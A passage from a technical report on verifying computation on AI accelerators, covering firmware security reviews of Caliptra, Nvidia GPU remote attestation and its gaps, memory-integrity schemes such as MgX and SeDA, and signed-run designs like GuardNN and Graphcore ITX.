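Certificates also accounted for most of the code. The first calculation took 533 lines of F*, including proofs, while the next layer took 24,241, of which 16,564 were for encoding certificates. Tao and colleagues ran the result on a microcontroller and compared it with a conventional implementation.

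| | Conventional | DICE* |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time, first calculation | 786 ms | 689 ms |
| Start-up time, certificate layer | 313 ms | 208 ms |
| Program size, first calculation | 72 KB | 68 KB |
| Program size, certificate layer | 92 KB | 92 KB |

The difference in the first calculation comes from a faster signature scheme, and the difference in the certificate layer comes from a simpler certificate library, rather than from verification itself. Still, given these figures, speed and size are not reasons to reject verified code.

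The proofs rely on 853 lines of unverified code specific to the microcontroller, and some of it is critical. One theorem is that access to the device secret is off when the calculation ends. On the test chip, the function that should turn access off is empty because the chip has no separate command for this. The unverified bootloader has to turn it off instead, and the theorem holds only if it does so correctly.

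The specification also differs slightly from the formula in the same paper, because it hashes the device secret before using it as the HMAC key. The difference looks harmless, but people still have to check that the specification is right, since a proof shows only that the code matches it. Tao and colleagues assume that the maker certifies only genuine devices, and they leave out attacks that disturb the chip electrically.

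### The 2023 review of Caliptra

Caliptra's developers write its firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and have relied on outside reviewers instead of a full proof. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes the NCC Group review that Microsoft commissioned. Two consultants spent 30 person-days examining the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. They looked for ways to leak the device secret, leave measurements out of key derivations or bypass the firmware checks.

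They made 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. None was critical.

One high-risk finding was in how the ROM verified firmware. The ROM shared a hash engine with the rest of the chip, and a lock determined which could use it. The ROM first checked whether the lock was held, then whether the rest of the chip held it. A malicious controller elsewhere on the chip could hold the lock during the first check, release it before the second, and take it again afterwards. The ROM would then proceed as if it held the lock, and the controller could make the engine hash a clean copy of the firmware while the ROM loaded a malicious one.

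The other problem was in DPE, which arranges its keys in a tree. Adding a key to one branch could change a setting that affected the keys in another. A component might then receive a certificate for one key and sign with a different one, so the verifier would reject a legitimate chip.

One informational finding was that a comment in the code that calculates S_RT swapped the slots for the input secret and the result. The code was correct, but a programmer who trusted the comment could have used one key in place of the other.

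The reviewers praised the use of Rust and found only one minor memory error. But the firmware contained hundreds of blocks of code in which the programmer had switched off some of Rust's protections, and the reviewers didn't have time to examine them all.

Kisliakov and colleagues checked the fixes in the week of 9 October 2023 and found one new weakness, which the developers also fixed. The reviewers write that every finding had been correctly fixed by 13 October, but their table lists 25 as fixed and one informational finding as "Risk Accepted".

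The reviewers also recommended blocking the rest of the chip from using the hash engine. In version 2.0 only Caliptra can use it, although CHIPS Alliance doesn't give the review as the reason. This change prevents that attack, but the 2026 flaw in the version 2.1 ROM, described earlier, had an effect similar to the attack's.

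## Remote attestation of an AI accelerator

A chip that measures its firmware and holds a certified signing key can produce an attestation report, but further checks, most of them done outside the chip, determine whether a customer should rely on it. Nvidia's H100 is a good example because it was the first commercial GPU with this kind of attestation, and outside researchers have since examined the process in detail.

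Suppose a company wants to run its model on one rented H100. The cloud operator assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory and isolates it from the operator. Before sending the model, the company has a verifier attest the GPU.

### From the nonce to the signed report

The verifier can be a program inside the CVM or an online service that receives evidence from it. The verifier generates a 32-byte nonce, which the driver in the CVM passes to the GPU.

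The verifier also collects five certificates. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, while the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The GPU's device identity key signs the attestation certificate, Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate, and the chain continues up to Nvidia's root. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a chain with any other number of certificates fails.

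As in DICE, the H100's attestation key depends on its firmware, and the key's certificate contains a firmware identifier. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results a verifier returns, includes a check that this identifier matches the attestation report. If the two differ, the key belongs to different firmware than the report describes.

Next, the verifier queries an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. This request includes its own nonce, and the service signs its response, so the operator can't replay a response from before a revocation.

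Revocation matters more for GPUs than for websites, whose certificates expire within months. An example published by Intel (2026), which runs the Trust Authority verification service, shows a GPU certificate that is valid until the end of the year 9999. If someone steals that GPU's key, customers are protected only if Nvidia finds out and revokes the certificate. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold. The verifier's result then includes a warning, and the customer needs a rule for whether to go ahead.

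The verifier now requests the report and checks its signature and nonce. Besides the 64 measurement records, the report contains the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. The security firm CENSUS tested H100s on Google's cloud. According to its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the measurements cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads.

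The H100 keeps these measurements in 64 hardware slots that firmware can extend but not overwrite, like the protected registers described earlier. Measuring all of a GPU's memory and registers would be impractical, so Nvidia selected the parts it considers most important for security, and customers have to trust that selection.

### Comparing the report with Nvidia's manifests

Nvidia publishes the allowed measurement values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. It releases drivers and VBIOS versions separately, so the verifier needs one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS. The verifier looks up both by the version numbers in the attestation report, checks their signatures and certificates, and merges them into one list. No measurement may have active values in both manifests. The verifier then compares each measurement in the report with its allowed values.

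If a measurement doesn't match, the customer may have trouble finding out why. The manifests label the records only by number, so a customer can see that record 12 is wrong but not which component it describes. The general part of Nvidia's troubleshooting guide, *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide – Common*, gives causes ranging from incorrect settings to an altered device. The table draws on both parts of the guide.

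| Check | What the customer trusts | Hostile cause of a failure | Harmless cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier's random number generator | Someone replayed an old report | A software fault |
| Certificate chain | Nvidia's root certificate and factory | The GPU is an imitation | A driver bug or a missing root file |
| Revocation | Nvidia's revocation service | The GPU's key has leaked | A network failure |
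| Report signature | The secrecy of the attestation key | Someone altered the report | Data corruption |
| Manifests | Nvidia's signing keys and choice of values | Someone forged or altered a manifest | A version without a manifest, or an expired certificate |
| Measurements | Nvidia's selection of what to measure | Someone altered the firmware or settings | Developer mode, or repaired memory |

The last entry refers to a fault-handling feature in some Hopper GPUs. When a memory channel fails, Nvidia can disable it permanently by programming fuses, and the GPU keeps working. But the GPU also measures these fuses, so the repair changes a measurement. With drivers older than 550.127.05, attestation fails with the same kind of error that tampering would cause. Nvidia says such failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver.

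The customer should check the "repaired memory" explanation before accepting it. The operator can install the newer driver and repeat the attestation. If the measurements still don't match, the repair wasn't the cause. Nvidia's general advice is similarly to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the machine if attestation still fails.

Expired certificates can also cause attestation to fail. In Intel's example, the certificates behind the two manifests expire in October and December 2027. A machine that passes today could fail after those dates even though nothing on it has changed, and its owner would have to install a version with a valid certificate.

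More seriously, old software with a known flaw can pass verification, because the verifier fetches the manifest for whatever version number is in the report. Nvidia can prevent this by revoking the certificate for the old manifest, and customers can add stricter rules. For example, one of Intel's sample policies accepts a GPU only if it has a particular driver version.

Such a rule needs testing, because the newest version may not work. CENSUS installed driver 565 instead of the recommended 550, and the virtual machine crashed.

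### Admitting work

In confidential mode, the GPU doesn't run customers' programs until software in the CVM sets it to a "ready" state. CENSUS points out that this state doesn't appear in the attestation report. A remote customer therefore has to trust the CVM's software to set it only after a successful check.

Customers can protect themselves by encrypting their model and having a server they control, called a key broker, release the key only if the evidence is satisfactory. They can later tell the broker to refuse, which prevents the CVM from getting the key the next time it starts. However, the CVM can't start work if the broker is unreachable.

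According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests. A customer with long-running work could ask for a new report every hour, but these reports would reveal only changes that affect the measurements.

### Binding the CPU and GPU reports

The GPU can't protect the model by itself, because the model first passes through the confidential virtual machine (CVM), where the driver holds the keys for communicating with the GPU. Intel therefore recommends composite attestation, in which the customer requires valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's report covers the software in the CVM.

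In Intel's version, the CVM sends both reports to Trust Authority. Intel checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's to Nvidia, and includes Nvidia's signed answer in its own signed result. The customer has to read the whole result. In one of Intel's examples, all the GPUs pass, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. Whether such a machine is acceptable depends on the customer's policy. The result in that example expires after five minutes.

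Two valid reports don't prove that the CPU and GPU are connected. In a version of Parno's cuckoo attack, the operator could run the CVM on one server, get a report from a genuine H100 in another, and attach the CVM to a different device that copies the model. Using one nonce for both reports would show that they are fresh, but it wouldn't prevent this attack, because the operator can send the same nonce to every machine it owns.

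To bind the two reports together, the customer needs evidence that:

- its encrypted connection ends inside the CVM that the CPU's report describes;
- the CVM runs an unmodified driver and refuses any GPU that fails attestation;
- the driver shares its encryption keys with the GPU that signed the report.

CENSUS had to build the connection between the reports itself, because Intel's composite method didn't work on Google's cloud when it ran its tests in 2025. Its procedure was as follows:

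1. The customer sends a nonce to a program in the CVM.
2. The program creates a new key pair and certificate. It obtains a CPU report that includes the nonce and the certificate's hash.
3. The customer checks the report's signature, measurements and nonce, and compares the hash with the certificate it received.
4. The customer opens an encrypted connection using that certificate.
5. The program generates another nonce, attests the GPU and returns the signed result.
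6. The customer checks the result and uploads its work over the same connection.

The hash in step 2 prevents the operator from intercepting the connection. If the operator substituted its own certificate, the hash in the CPU's report wouldn't match it. The customer relies on the program to generate a fresh nonce for the GPU, which is reasonable only if the CPU's measurements cover the program.

Attestation must also cover the driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified driver and still passing GPU attestation. According to the reply, Nvidia's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the key exchange or leak the keys while the GPU's report still looked normal.

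On Intel systems, the CPU's report contains a measurement of the CVM's first firmware and four registers that work like PCRs. If the start-up code measures the kernel, and the kernel checks every block of the disk against a measured hash, those values also cover the driver. CENSUS calculated some of them in advance from a standard Ubuntu image. It also reproduced the measurement of Google's virtual firmware with a tool from Google, but Google doesn't publish that firmware's source code.

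The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The driver has to confirm during this exchange that the other side holds the certified GPU's private key. Otherwise, a device in the middle could agree on its own keys with the driver and pass the attestation request to a genuine GPU. Nvidia's driver authenticates the GPU during the exchange and fetches the report through the resulting session.

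Resetting the GPU destroys these keys, so the customer has to repeat the attestation after every reset. Gu and colleagues found that during the session, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. An operator who changed that metadata might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers recommend encrypting the metadata too.

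The binding also depends on the CPU's signing key staying secret. An operator who extracts that key with a physical attack such as TEE.fail can sign an attestation report for a CVM that doesn't exist.

### Many GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper systems, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one CVM. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs.

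The switches therefore handle unencrypted data, and a compromised switch could copy it. Nvidia includes the switches in the attestation for this mode. The GPU results can also list each GPU's physical connections to the switches, which should let a verifier check that the attested GPUs and switches belong to the same machine.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic as well, so tapping the connection does not reveal the data. Up to eight Blackwell GPUs can share a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

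One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, and the result contains an overall verdict and details for each GPU. In another of Intel's examples, one GPU passes and another fails because its manifests are for the wrong versions, so the overall verdict is false. The customer could reject the whole machine or take only the failed GPU out of service. The latter is harder if the model needs all eight GPUs, or if the failed GPU has already exchanged data with the others.

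Attesting a rack, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 with its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, is a larger problem. A verifier that handled the GPUs in groups of eight would need nine requests. An operator could pass all nine with the same eight GPUs unless the verifier compared the GPUs' identities, and even 72 different identities wouldn't prove that the GPUs were in the same rack.

In the abstract of a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list binding separate components together among the open challenges in attestation, because without it an attacker can relay reports or substitute devices. They also mention inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

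### What customers can check today

Nvidia has released Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that support attestation. In August 2025, Nvidia still limited Hopper's ordinary confidential mode to one GPU per CVM and described the limit as temporary. Nvidia's 2026 documentation for Blackwell lists the B200 and B300, which support up to eight GPUs per CVM, and the RTX PRO 6000. In Nvidia's tests on a B300 system, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

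Blackwell can also encrypt the connection to the CPU in hardware, which avoids copying data through a shared buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say this requires a compatible CPU and supported firmware and drivers, so a Blackwell GPU alone doesn't guarantee it.

Support for Rubin is harder to judge. VentureBeat reported from CES 2026 that the Rubin NVL72 would encrypt every connection among its CPUs and GPUs. Nvidia now says the system is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin alongside Hopper and Blackwell. But in May, Red Hat (2026) still described confidential computing on Rubin as a future feature, and in June Intel listed only the H100 and B200 as supported GPUs. Before relying on rack-wide attestation, a customer should ask the cloud provider for a working example of an attestation report.

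Google's TPUs use Titan, a root-of-trust chip that Google designed. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), an article on roots of trust in AI accelerators, compares the TPU v5p with Nvidia's Hopper. A root of trust is useful to a customer only if it produces evidence the customer can check. Google also operates the machines that customers rent, so any signed reports would lack the separation between maker and operator described earlier.

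For remote attestation, a customer needs Caliptra's signed PCRs and certificates, the chip maker's root certificate, reference values for the rest of the chip's firmware, and a way to send a nonce to Caliptra. Having Caliptra on the chip doesn't guarantee that the customer gets all of these, so two accelerators with the same Caliptra block could give customers very different amounts of evidence.

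| System | What a customer can check | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | One GPU, or eight GPUs with four switches | Released |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink | Released |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Hardware in production; rack-wide binding still an open problem |
| Google TPU with Titan | Whatever evidence Google provides | Titan in use; customer attestation depends on Google |
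| Accelerators with Caliptra | Firmware, security settings and update history | Design released; customer attestation depends on the chip maker |

### Reliance on Nvidia

Nvidia issues each GPU's identity, selects the measurements, publishes the reference values and often runs the verifier, so it could defeat every check if it were dishonest. Customers are more likely to notice the practical effects of depending on one company. If Nvidia's verification service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error, and the nonce may expire before the customer can retry. Intel strongly recommends an Nvidia access key for production use because Nvidia doesn't guarantee the service without one. Nvidia also collects IP addresses and identifying information about GPUs from customers who use the version of its service for development.

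Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, so adding Intel doesn't give customers an independent check on the GPU. They still depend on Nvidia for the GPU, much as they depend on Intel for the CPU. CENSUS argues that Intel could re-sign an altered CPU report without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. It also found a bug in Intel's verification service and advises customers to compare the service's result with the original report.

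Customers can avoid Nvidia's verification service by running the comparison themselves. The program described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* does this inside the CVM but still downloads manifests and revocation answers from Nvidia. Intel offers a similar option with the same limitation. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that runs on the customer's premises and stores copies of the manifests and revocation data so that it can work on an isolated network. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it. Stored revocation data can be out of date, so an isolated verifier might accept a GPU whose certificate Nvidia recently revoked.

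Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates the security of its remote service as "highest" and that of both alternatives as "high". This ranking makes sense for customers who trust Nvidia more than their own administrators. Nvidia runs the remote service in an enclave that can be attested, which limits what Nvidia's staff can do to it. But customers worried about Nvidia would prefer to compare the accelerator's measurements with the reference values themselves. Nvidia then couldn't falsify the verdict for one customer alone, though it could still publish bad reference values.

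Public manifests make that harder to do secretly. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows how anyone can list and download Nvidia's manifests. Customers can keep and compare copies, so Nvidia would risk discovery if it gave one customer different values. According to the page, the entries in a network card's manifest don't identify the product they apply to, and the awkward placement of the signing certificate makes independent checking harder.

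Public manifests still can't reveal a back door in the firmware. Outsiders can look for one if the firmware is open source and they can build it and get the published hash. CENSUS reproduced the hash of the Intel program that signs CPU reports, but couldn't reproduce the hash of the module that isolates CVMs because Intel offered no method for doing so. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but most of the firmware inside the GPU remains closed.

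For closed firmware, an independent laboratory could inspect the source under a confidentiality agreement and sign the hashes of the versions it approves. Customers could then require signatures from both Nvidia and the laboratory. The model by Birkholz and colleagues allows this because reference values can come from a party other than the manufacturer. Nvidia would have to grant access to its code, and the laboratory would have to review each new release before these customers could adopt it.

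The laboratory's signature would cover the firmware but not the GPU's identity. To vouch for the identity too, the laboratory would need inspectors at the factory when Nvidia puts the keys into the chips.

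## From a trusted start to a verified computation

Suppose an accelerator passes attestation at nine o'clock while running version A, and an attacker exploits a bug in A at ten. The chip has loaded nothing new, so a new attestation report would still show the measurements of A.

Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Banks and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes code after the device has copied it into working memory but before it runs. On a rented accelerator, the gap can last as long as the job, which may be weeks for training.

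Checking more often shortens the gap, but malware can delete itself before each check and return afterwards. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) presents a defence for small devices, in which protected hardware records when the program memory last changed. Malware that deletes itself changes that memory, so the record shows a recent time. In the paper's evaluation, the design had low enough overhead even for cheap embedded devices. It would help less on an accelerator, which loads new programs and data all day for legitimate reasons.

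Even unmodified code can produce the wrong result if the operator gives it the wrong data. Tracing the program's path, as Lindenmeier and colleagues do, doesn't show which weights it used. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that a trusted host or a secure channel to the GPU often doesn't show in detail what the GPU is doing.

For a language model, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that someone has to check as

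y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, F the program, W the weights, x the prompt and r the random seed that the program uses to choose among likely words. A record that omits any of these leaves the operator a way to cheat.

| Missing from the record | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run a smaller or more heavily compressed model |
| Prompt | Drop half of a long document to save work |
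| Program | Skip layers |
| Seed | Try many seeds and return the answer it prefers |
| Output | Attach a valid record to a different answer |

A record of training also needs the starting weights, the training data in order, and settings such as the learning rate.

### Checking 140 GB of weights against 48 bytes

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. One SHA-384 hash of the whole file would fit in a protected register, but the chip would have to read all 140 GB to check any part of it. A hash tree lets the chip check one part at a time.

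Take a file with four chunks. The chip hashes each chunk to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, then hashes the results in pairs:

a = H(h1 || h2)

b = H(h3 || h4)

root = H(a || b)

Only the root needs protection. To check chunk 3 later, the chip hashes the chunk, joins the result to h4 and hashes again to get b. It then joins a to b, hashes once more and compares the result with the root. The values h4 and a can come from ordinary memory, because a false value would produce the wrong root. The order of joining depends on the chunk's position, so an attacker can't swap two genuine chunks undetected.

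Splitting 140 GB into chunks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) gives 133,515 chunks. The tree needs 18 levels above them, since 17 levels would cover only 2^17 = 131,072. The chip can check any chunk against the 48-byte root with 18 neighbouring hashes, which take 18 × 48 = 864 bytes. A plain list of the chunk hashes would take 6.4 MB, and the chip would have to either store the list securely or read all of it for every check.

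If the chip keeps the weights in memory that an attacker can't reach, it only needs to check them once, when it loads them. Otherwise it has to check each chunk on every read. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, that means 133,515 checks per pass. Reading the neighbouring hashes would add only about 115 MB, or 0.08%, but the chip would also have to hash 140 GB on every pass. Hashing at that speed takes far more circuitry than the register does.

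### Old data with a valid check value

The weights stay the same while a model answers questions, so one root can cover them throughout. Intermediate results change constantly, because each layer of a neural network writes its results to memory for the next layer to read, and the results from the next input then overwrite them.

A chip can protect such data by storing a keyed hash, called a message authentication code (MAC), with each block. An attacker can't calculate a matching MAC for an altered block, but can copy a block with its MAC and put both back after the chip has written newer data to the same address. The old MAC still matches the old data, so an attacker could feed one customer's intermediate results into another customer's answer.

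The usual defence is to include the block's address and a version number that increases with every write:

MAC = H_key(data, address || version)

The chip then has to keep track of the latest version number for each block. Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment for CPUs, uses a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic. The version numbers take up too much space to keep on the chip, but if they are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old one along with the old data and the old MAC. Secure processors therefore build a hash tree over the version numbers and keep its root on the chip. Every write changes the root, so old version numbers no longer match it.

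The tree slows memory reads, because checking one read can require several more. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports that a conventional tree slowed a simulated accelerator by 15% when running neural networks and by 24% when training them.

Their alternative is to calculate the version numbers instead of storing them. A CPU can't do this because it may write to any address at any time. A neural-network accelerator usually writes each layer's results once per input, in an order fixed in advance, so the input number and the layer number together identify the write. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the results of layer 3 for input 7 have version number

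7 × 256 + 3 = 1,795

For input 8, the same layer has version number 2,051. If an attacker puts back the results from input 7, the check fails because the chip calculates the MAC with 2,051, but the stored MAC was made with 1,795. The chip needs only a couple of counters and no tree. It can process 2^56 inputs before it has to change its key.

MgX also computes each MAC over a larger block of data. An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic, but one for every kilobyte adds only 0.8%. Accelerators move data in large pieces, so they rarely have to read a whole kilobyte to get a few bytes.

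### What memory protection costs

Hua and colleagues report that MgX slows the accelerator by less than 1%. They simulated an open-source accelerator design and its memory running four image-recognition networks. They found no open design for training, so they estimated the overhead of training from the steps used in inference and left out the weight updates.

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated MgX again and reported slowdowns of 10.93% with 64-byte blocks and 4.28% with 512-byte blocks. These results show how much the slowdown depends on block size. They don't contradict the original figure, which used larger blocks.

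SeDA reduces the overhead further by combining the MACs of a whole layer into one value with XOR, which compares values bit by bit. One value per layer is small enough to stay on the chip. However, XOR gives the same result in any order, so if each MAC depended only on its block's contents, an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the combined value. SeDA therefore also computes each MAC from the block's address, version, layer and position.

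Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*. They report almost no slowdown, less than 1.6% more energy use and, on a simulated server chip, 0.12% more memory traffic. That chip was modelled on Google's first TPU, with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Current data-centre accelerators have more than a hundred times as much, and their encryption and MAC circuits would have to process data at that rate.

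In *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, Xuan, Fu and colleagues (November 2026) present Seculor, which plans the checks when it compiles the network. Neighbouring pieces of an image overlap, and Seculor chooses its blocks so that the chip doesn't check the overlaps twice. It performed 50.2% better on average than earlier secure designs, but its latency overhead still reached 1.69× on the largest simulated chip. Doubling the memory bandwidth hardly helped in their tests, because the encryption circuits had become the bottleneck.

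| Design | Reported cost | Simulated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tree | 15% slower for inference, 24% for training | Four image networks |
| MgX, 1 KB per MAC | Under 1% slower | The same four networks |
| MgX, 64 or 512 bytes per MAC | 10.93% or 4.28% slower | 13 networks on a server chip |
| SeDA | Under 1% slower | The same 13 networks |
| Seculor | Latency overhead of up to 1.69× | Three image networks |

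All of these figures come from simulations, mostly of networks that are tiny by current standards. Seculor also relies on a memory pattern that is known in advance, and it leaves transformers with variable-length inputs, which include most language models in use, to future work. A version-number scheme could probably handle these models, since a language model normally writes its stored results for each token once. But a server handling hundreds of conversations reuses the same memory in an unpredictable order, so it would have to track which conversation each block belonged to.

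Checking a whole layer at once also means using data before the check has finished. In Seculor, the chip calculates with the data while it accumulates the layer's MAC, and discards the results if the MAC is wrong. This is safe as long as no result leaves the chip unencrypted before the check is complete.

### GuardNN: signing the whole run

MACs protect data from tampering in memory, but a remote customer never sees them. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) adds a signed record of what the accelerator did. The customer doesn't have to trust the host computer, even though it still decides which operations to run.

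A run goes as follows:

1. The customer obtains the accelerator's public key and certificate and agrees on a session key with it. The accelerator clears its memory, counters and hashes.
2. The customer sends encrypted weights and an encrypted input through the host. The accelerator decrypts them, hashes them and stores them in protected memory.
3. The host sends instructions, one layer at a time. The accelerator executes each one and adds it, with its arguments, to a running hash, much as a PCR accumulates measurements.
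4. The accelerator encrypts the output for the customer.
5. On a final instruction, it signs the hashes of the input, the weights, the output and the instruction sequence with its private key.

The instruction set has no command that outputs secrets unencrypted, so the host can't read the customer's data, whatever commands it sends. The host can still corrupt the result, for example by skipping a layer, but the instruction hash would then differ from that of the correct run.

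A valid signature therefore shows that a chip with this certified key took in an input and weights with these hashes, ran instructions with this hash, and produced an output with this hash. If the customer switched on integrity protection, it also shows that the chip detected no changes to its external memory. This assumes that the maker certified a genuine chip, that the key hasn't leaked and that the chip calculates correctly.

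The signature doesn't establish that these were the right weights or instructions. The customer can hash its own input and weights, but the correct instruction hash is harder to obtain, because scheduling software on the host may split a layer in several valid ways, each with a different hash. The customer has to either compile the model itself or get the full list of instructions and check that they implement the intended network.

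This explains a disagreement about GuardNN. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) argues that GuardNN doesn't guarantee integrity, because an attacker who controls the CPU can tamper with the instruction schedule. GuardNN doesn't prevent such tampering, but it leaves evidence that is useful only to a customer who knows what the schedule should have been.

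Hua and colleagues don't list a nonce among the signed values either. Without one, the operator could answer a repeated question with an old output and its old signature. The answer would be correct, but the chip would have done no new work, which matters if the customer pays for each run.

The prototype, which ran on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA), encrypted data but didn't check its integrity. It was at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected design. The figures for integrity checking come from simulation. The paper's text gives an average overhead of 1.05% for inference, but one of its tables lists 1.05×, so the real figure is probably 5%.

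Signing took 4.8 milliseconds per output on the prototype's small processor. Whether that is negligible, as Hua and colleagues describe it, depends on the network. The fastest 8-bit configuration processed 249 images a second with AlexNet, or one every 4 milliseconds, so signing each output separately would take longer than computing it. An operator could instead sign outputs in batches.

### Graphcore's ITX

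GuardNN was a research prototype on a reprogrammable chip. Graphcore and Microsoft built similar protection, called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), into a commercial AI chip, the GC200 IPU (Vaswani et al.). ITX takes up less than 1% of the chip's area.

The IPU's root of trust, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), is a separate microcontroller on the same board. It generates a device secret when it first starts and derives its keys with a variant of DICE. It also controls a "trusted mode" in which the host can't reach the IPU's memory or settings. The IPU can leave this mode only through a reset that erases its memory.

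In the version that Vaswani and colleagues tested, the customer compiles the whole training job in advance on a machine it trusts. The compiler produces an encrypted program and a job manifest, which contains the program's hash and lists the data that the job will read at each stage. The host then asks the CCU to set up the job, and the CCU signs a report covering:

- the IPU's security settings and the small program that loads the job;
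- the job manifest;
- the certificates of everyone taking part;
- who supplies each stream of data and who may receive the trained model;
- the saved checkpoint, if any, from which training resumes.

The participants check this report before they send the CCU their decryption keys. Attestation covers one particular job, whereas an H100's report covers only firmware and settings. For example, a hospital that agreed to train one model on its records could withhold its key from any other job.

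During training, the IPU reads encrypted data in frames of up to 1 kilobyte. Each frame carries a number that identifies its stream and its position. The program on the IPU has the next expected number, so the host can't repeat or reorder frames without causing an error. These numbers serve the same purpose as version numbers for data from outside the chip. Intermediate results don't need this protection because they stay in the chip's own memory, which holds about 900 MB.

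The compiler also fixes the order of all calculations and data movements in advance, so the program's hash covers almost everything that will happen. This leaves much less that can go wrong between checking the program and running it. However, the prototype didn't yet check this hash after decrypting the program. The host couldn't forge a program without the developer's key, but the developer could presumably encrypt a different program from the one in the manifest without the hospital in the example finding out.

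Vaswani and colleagues ran their tests on one IPU on a development board from 2020, at a reduced speed of 900 MHz. They trained three small image networks on 50,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and reported an overhead of less than 5%. For the largest network, ResNet-110, training took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, a difference of 3%.

For the smallest network, the overhead was 58%. Most of it came from setting up the job and clearing the chip afterwards, and only 4% of the extra time came from encryption during training. In a job that runs for days, the setup time would be negligible. But the tests don't show how ITX performs on a model too large for one chip, which requires moving data between IPUs. The prototype doesn't encrypt the links between IPUs, so they are open to physical attack.

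Nvidia's design requires trust in more of the host than ITX does, because the GPU relies on a driver in a confidential virtual machine. ITX can work with a host that has no confidential virtual machine.

| | Graphcore ITX, as tested | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Host CPU | Untrusted | Must isolate the virtual machine |
| Operating system and driver | Untrusted | Trusted, inside the virtual machine |
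| Order of operations | Fixed by the customer's compiler | Decided by software on the host as it runs |
| Trusted memory | On the chip | In the same package as the GPU |
| Other trusted parts | The CCU, the controller linking it to the IPU, and the compiler | The CPU maker and its attestation service |

Compiling jobs in advance makes ITX less flexible. It suits training, where the developer knows the data and the number of steps. Vaswani and colleagues say that ITX can also serve a small, fixed group of users directly, but that a service with many changing users would need a trusted server in front of it. That server would bring back some of the software that ITX was designed to leave out.

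ITX also produces a different kind of evidence from GuardNN. With ITX, a recipient who can decrypt the trained model with the job's key has good reason to believe that the model came from that job. But anyone who holds the key could encrypt a different model with it, so the file wouldn't convince an outsider. GuardNN's signature would convince an outsider because only the accelerator can produce it.

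### Recomputation by a second party

A customer who doesn't trust the chip's maker can have someone else repeat the calculation. This costs as much as the original run, but checking a random sample is much cheaper. If an operator cheats on 1% of its answers and the customer rechecks 300, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The operator must not be able to tell in advance which answers the customer will check. The second party needs the weights, the prompt and the seed, so this method doesn't suit a secret model unless its owner does the checking.

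Two machines may also get different results from the same computation even when nobody has cheated. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Solberg notes that a language model's results change with the software, the order of additions and how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that word.

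The parties can agree on software that always adds in the same order, which may be slower, or they can accept small differences. The TOPLOC method accepts them by having the operator store a compact fingerprint of intermediate values, which a checker with the model compares with its own. The check is then statistical, and an operator might make changes small enough to stay within the tolerance.

If the customer has no machine of its own, several providers can run the job and a referee can settle any dispute. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that only one provider has to be honest. But if the providers all belong to the same group or use the same faulty chip, they could agree on a wrong answer.

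### Cryptographic proofs

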